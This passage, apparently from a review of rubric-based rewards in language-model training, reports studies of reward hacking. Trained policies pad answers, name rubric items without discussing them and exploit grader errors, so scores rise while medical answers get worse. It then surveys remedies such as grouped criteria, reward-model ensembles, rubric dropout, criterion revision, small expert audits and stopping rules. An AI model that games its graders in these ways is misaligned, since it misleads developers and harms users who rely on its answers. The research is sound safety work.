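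In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did better than any of these rewards. Each example was the best of six answers by rubric score, and training on them gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Selecting among a few answers with a rubric therefore did no visible harm here, unlike reinforcement learning against one. The comparison isn't exact, because the examples came from a published dataset, not from the model itself. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

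### Reading the incentive before training

If a reward encourages padding, it should be possible to see this without training anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The researchers made one change to an answer, graded it again and recorded the change in reward. A paraphrase with the same meaning served as a control. In this table the rewards run from 0 to 100:

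| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | One rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

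Under the weighted sum, a model that deletes the key advice and names one more item gains about 6 points. Grouping removes the points for naming an item, and ProRubric also heavily penalizes the needless test.

But deleting the key advice lowers the reward only slightly under every rule, including those meant to protect it. This is probably because the untrained model's answers rarely meet every criterion in a group, so they usually earn no credit for the group that a deletion could remove. The researchers' formula for the incentive is consistent with this explanation. If a model becomes more likely to meet one criterion, its expected reward rises in proportion to the group's weight times the probability that it meets all the other criteria in the group. With four other criteria, each met half the time independently, that probability is 1/16. A grouped reward therefore discourages padding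 from the start, but gives a strong incentive to add the vital advice only once the model usually meets the group's other criteria.

The researchers repeated the test on dialogue, science and writing, with one more change, which added correct and relevant material nobody had asked for. They also trained a model in each field and measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition.

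| Field | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added material | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The reward for naming items is largest in medicine, where answers also declined most, as expected. The reward for added material is almost as large in writing, yet answers there improved, and the researchers have no explanation. They thought writers might work new material into the text instead of appending it, but when they compared the two, placement hardly affected the reward. The test before training can expose a bad incentive, but it did not predict whether answers would get better or worse.

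Science also differs in that its criteria require work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so a model can't satisfy them by mentioning a term. Of the 300 naming changes, 195 left the reward unchanged. Grouping the original criteria, rating the whole list or rewriting each criterion separately recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. Aggregation alone therefore explains little of the decline in science. The science rubrics were also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria per question instead of about 30, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

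Even the decline in science depends on which model judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it chose a winner. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, although its appropriateness score had fallen.

### Weighing the explanations

The evidence for grader errors is the most direct, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the grader and the outcome changed. But judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader, so better grading was not enough.

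In the aggregation experiments, grouping criteria changes the grader's task as well as the scoring rule, because the grader gives one verdict on a whole group instead of separate verdicts that are combined by formula. The most common grader error in the other study was to accept a compound requirement that the answer only partly met. Lv and colleagues avoided this problem with their prerequisite graph, which combines separately graded criteria and also did better than a sum.

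*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows signs of grader error. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, graded the physician criteria as well. It passed criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 27.5% of cases before training and in 44% to 46% afterwards. Under Doubao-lite's grading, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28, so much of the measured damage depends on the choice of grader. All the training runs used the same grader, so they do not show how much a better one would have helped.

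A further experiment supports the missing-criteria explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric raised it to 43.1, a gain of 17 points. This is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes correct partly different problems. But the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria used in the test, and it carried a sixth to a third of the total weight, so some of the gain comes directly from rewarding what the test measures.

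When answers get worse in some respect, it is also hard to tell whether the rubric lacked a criterion for it or other criteria outweighed it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts whose rubrics included criteria for conciseness. Scores on those criteria fell steadily while the total rose. The theorem on incomplete objectives cannot explain this, since conciseness was in the proxy and its decline was outweighed by gains on other criteria.

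They then tried a remedy for each problem. To correct the balance, they sorted the criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. They converted an answer's score on each dimension into standard deviations from the average of the eight answers to the same prompt, and weighted the dimensions equally. To make up for missing criteria, they added the score of a reward model trained on human preferences, after removing the part that the rubric already predicted. The table gives results, averaged over the last third of training, on Arena-Hard, a chat test that compares answers with reference answers.

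| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 |
| Five dimensions, equally weighted without rescaling | 64.8 |
| Five dimensions, rescaled and equally weighted | 72.5 |
| Reward model alone | 77.1 |
| Five dimensions and reward model, overlap removed | 79.6 |

On this test, adding what the rubric lacked helped more than correcting the balance. But the comparison favours the reward model, because Arena-Hard itself measures preferences between whole answers. Unlike in the medical study, every trained model did better than the untrained one. Equal weights without rescaling made things worse, because dimensions with widely spread scores then dominated. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes a related problem with graders that give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If a grader's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer meets one criterion,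 but only from 0.4 to 0.6 for another, equal weights give the first criterion four times the effect, even though the grader judges both correctly.

Other groups propose different repairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) blames compensation and sets the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that changes made during training don't fix the rubric's faults, so it repairs the rubric beforehand. Yang and colleagues found that giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most led to a lower score from Claude than ordinary training did, 27.0% compared with 28.2%. They suggest this is because the model is learning to exploit those criteria.

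None of the repaired rewards in the medical study restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1 without losing most of the gain in coverage. ProRubric still adds up points across its groups, so a model can offset a failure in one group with points from another. The model trained with it also writes answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Judges without a rubric disagreed about the result: DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the medical pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

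Language models gave all these verdicts on the trained answers. On HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65). In the category for complex responses, it agreed with them clearly less than they agreed with each other (0.45 against 0.57). Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but neither study had them read the trained models' answers. It is therefore unknown whether patients would find the vital advice in a 10,000-character answer, or how many would stop reading before they reached it.

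## Ways to check and correct a proxy

A developer who can't afford to have physicians grade every answer can usually pay them to grade a few hundred, which is enough to correct an average score that is too high or too low. Errors specific to one reward model or criterion, missing criteria, and training that goes on too long need other remedies.

### Correcting an average with a small audit

Suppose a grader gives 10,000 answers an average score of 0.80. Experts read another 200 answers, drawn the same way, and give them an average of 0.70. The grader gives these 200 an average of 0.81, which is 0.11 too high. If it overrates the original 10,000 by the same amount, their true average is about 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69.

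Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this correction, which survey statisticians already knew in a similar form, into a general method. It gives a 95% interval of

±1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / 200 + variance of the grader's scores / 10,000)

The corrected estimate is more precise than the experts' average of 0.70 alone. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the grader's scores 0.20 and the grader's errors 0.10. The corrected estimate is then accurate to ±0.014, while the experts' average is accurate only to ±0.035. Reaching ±0.014 without the grader would take about 1,160 expert readings.

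The method makes no assumption about how good the grader is, but it requires the audited answers to come from the same source as the others. If experts read only answers that users complained about, the correction will probably be wrong for the rest. The grader must also be independent of the audited answers. If a developer has adjusted the rubric to fit them, the grader's errors on those answers will be unusually small, and so will the correction. The method treats the experts' scores as the target, so any bias in them stays in the estimate.

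This correction fixes only the average score. An average error of 0.11 could mean that the grader overrates 11% of the answers by a full point and is right about the rest. Subtracting 0.11 from every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n would still pick the overrated answers.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain in precision can disappear. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of answers and the experts accept 70%. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the interval is ±0.042 if the grader and the experts disagree on 10% of answers. If they disagree on 22.5%, as often as physicians disagreed with each other on HealthBench, it is ±0.065, slightly wider than the ±0.064 from 200 expert verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing from the data how much to rely on the grader:

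estimate = expert average + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on audited answers)

In the first example, λ = 1 gives 0.69 and λ = 0 gives the experts' 0.70. With enough data, the result is at least as precise as the experts' verdicts alone. With very few labels it can be less precise, so evalstats, the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), requires at least 15 labelled cases. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people judge single documents but the score applies to a whole query. The paper tests the adapted method on a public benchmark and in a live product.

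Developers need a new audit whenever the policy changes, because the grader's errors change with the answers. Suppose an audit finds that the grader's average of 0.80 is 0.11 too high, so the true average is 0.69. Further training then raises the grader's average to 0.88. The old correction would suggest a true average of 0.77, but if the policy has learned to exploit the grader and the error is now 0.22, the true average has fallen to 0.66. In the medical run that Yang and colleagues tracked on HealthBench-Hard, the gap between the training grader's score and Claude's widened from 29 to 44 points, so a correction of 29 points would have left the later policy overrated by 15.

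Comparing two models is even riskier, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader by J, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. An older correction needs only these two shares, but shares measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using the same correction for both models can then rank the worse one first with high statistical confidence, as happened in Fiedler's case study. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between the models, a shared correction was worse than none. Checking whether sharing is safe requires labeled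 answers from both models, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores reduces the effect of each mistake. Suppose one reward model gives an off-topic answer a score of 3 and four others give it −1, while all five give a decent answer 0.5. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to go off topic. Under the average of the five, the off-topic answer scores −0.2, below the decent answer's 0.5.

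Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much such models differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

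Each ensemble had five reward models, pretrained either together or separately. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen with a single large reward model beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time. The ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and the one with separate pretraining reached 90%. More cautious ways of combining the members' scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average, rarely did better than the plain average. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, that model's score often kept rising while a stronger reward model's score fell. With separately pretrained ensembles, this happened only at the smallest size.

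An ensemble of reward models can't correct a mistake that all its members make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the members gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from their training data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that such answers are good.

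Pretraining each reward model separately also takes a lot of computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, such as putting several output layers on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several reward models. However, the results above suggest that sharing a network reduces the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, by Yang and colleagues, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair. The grader still judges the full rubric in one request, so the method requires no extra grading.

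Suppose two answers both score 10 points above the average for their prompt, one because of a single 10-point criterion and the other because of ten 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and only 1.6 for the second. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore less reliable than the reward for an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

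The table shows Claude's scores on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and field | Best, no dropout | Best, 50% dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
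| 4 billion parameters, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In medicine, stopping the larger model's ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better policy than training to the end with dropout. Too much dropout is harmful, since removing 60% of the criteria lowered the late score to 27.7.

Most of these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only the smaller model's medical training with 50% dropout. The late score was 26.2 in the first run but 23.1 in the repeat, no better than without dropout. The larger model's 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

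Many rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria all require clear organisation, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes it half the time. This raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was for the smaller model in medicine, but in an earlier pair of runs there, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

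Neither version helps if the grader makes the same mistake on most criteria, or if the rubric omits something important. Dropout can also remove a vital safety criterion for a step. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tested this.

### Adding and rewriting criteria

The simplest remedy for a known fault is a criterion that penalises it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such fault, self-praise, as in "The following advice is the most relevant". Penalising self-praise would stop it from raising the score if the penalty were larger than the points gained and the grader noticed the fault. The RIFL method adds a fixed set of such penalties to the rubric. Somebody has to discover and describe each fault first, so a fixed list can't cover new faults that appear later in training.

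OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, generates new rubric criteria during training. For each prompt, it takes eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier policy. The language model o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into criteria and gives them weights. The method then removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the rubric before the next update. One new criterion rewarded answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

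Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general and expert questions. They tested it on human-written rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, and on AlpacaEval, a chat test that also reports win rates adjusted for length.

| Criteria used in training | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | Wins adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
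| With fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With new criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With new criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

New criteria from pairs improved every result. But adjusting for length removes most of the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval, and the fixed criteria then do about as well as the new ones.

They also prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. If the missing criteria are worth 20 points in total, adding one worth 8 lowers this limit by 40%. The proof assumes that the target is a weighted sum, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the criteria in the rubric are correct and correctly weighted. Adding a wrong criterion can increase the error.

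Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, revise existing criteria instead. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, they found that graders give credit for missing content. To measure this, they took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited answers and GPT-5.4-mini to 70%.

MetaRubric therefore has the grader give three scores for each criterion, which measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, it increases the weight of groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. In one example, the penalty for overstating a study's findings grew from 6 points to 8. A language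 model also rewrites unclear criteria.

On HealthBench-Hard, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 for accuracy before training, 10.6 after training with a fixed rubric and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 without revising the rubric, so the improvement may not require revision. A new model trained from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon conclude that the revisions help because they respond to the policy's errors at each stage. All these results come from single runs.

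### Who checks the revised rubric

If a language model writes the criteria, someone has to check them. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues' paper, a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. They mention the statement "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable detail that the rubric would overlook. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this statement would reward a mistake. The human-written rubrics in their test can show whether the policy improved overall, but not whether any particular new criterion is correct.

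MetaRubric has more safeguards. It accepts a revision only if the revision brings the grader more than 0.02 closer to a reference panel's verdicts on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the criterion's meaning is unchanged. The model that proposes the revision isn't given the held-out answers. But GPT-5.4-mini grades the training answers, proposes revisions, reviews them and serves as the reference panel, so it can make the same mistake about a medical requirement in every role.

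The most independent evidence for MetaRubric comes from PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with expert answers of yes, no or maybe. MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points over ordinary training on a fixed rubric. The best of the other training algorithms came within 2 points of MetaRubric for all three models, so most of this gain doesn't depend on revising the rubric either. Experts could check the revised criteria directly by reading a random sample, which takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

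### When to stop training

Even an improved proxy can fail under too much optimisation, so developers also need a rule for when to stop. These are the main options:

| Rule | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when a held-out score peaks | New questions, or a reward model trained on separate data | The held-out score makes the same mistakes as the proxy |
| Stop when a stronger grader's score peaks | Regular grading by a more expensive model | The stronger grader uses the same incomplete rubric, or has its own biases |
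| Stop at a fixed divergence from the base policy | The probabilities that both policies give to answers | The limit doesn't suit the proxy or the training method |

A held-out score can come from the same grader scoring answers to new questions. This shows whether the policy has merely memorised its training questions, but a policy that has learned to exploit the grader will do so on new questions too. A separate reward model is a better check. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and used one for training and the other for measurement. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models had the same pretraining, however, so the gap may understate how much the policy exploited the first one. In Eisenstein and colleagues' own experiments, reward models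 that shared pretraining with the one choosing the answers rated those answers higher than reward models with different pretraining did.

Their main check was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it had a similar weakness. PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on that data, detected more cases in which quality fell as training continued. A developer who relied on the larger reward model could therefore have stopped training too late.

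Yang and colleagues used Claude only every 20 steps because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training grader, but that was often enough to reveal the decline. A stronger grader given the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out, which is why the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study could reverse its preference when it judged without a rubric. A developer can ask for judgements with and without the rubric and investigate if they differ. Measuring the self-internalization gap costs less than running a second grader, but it can't reveal a bad rubric either.

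A fixed divergence budget requires no grading during training, but someone has to choose its size. The divergence at which the target starts to fall depends on the reward model, the amount of data and the optimisation method, and the law for how much divergence the comparisons can support doesn't predict it. A small budget can also allow a large change in one feature. If the base policy writes 8% of its answers as lists, raising this to 50% needs a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats, about the maximum for best-of-4. A chi-squared penalty is stricter about answers that the base policy almost never gives, but it doesn't correct the reward either.

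A check also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose a policy. Checking every 20 steps for 600 steps gives 30 scores. If the policy's quality stayed the same and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average. Ten versions of the rubric would give 300 scores, and the highest would be 2.9 points too high on average. Measuring the chosen policy again on new questions removes this overestimate, but not a systematic error, such as a preference for long answers, which would also have influenced the choice.

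The final measurement should therefore come from experts whose scores played no part in the selection. Auditing 200 answers at each of 30 checks would take 6,000 readings, so a more practical approach is to find the likely peak with a stronger grader and then audit a few policies around it. With the spread of errors assumed in the first example, the difference between two audited policies is accurate to about ±0.02, which is barely enough to detect a decline like the one from 0.38 to 0.36 in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader. If the developer then picks the policy with the best audit result, that result is again likely to be slightly too high, so an unbiased estimate requires a new set of answers.
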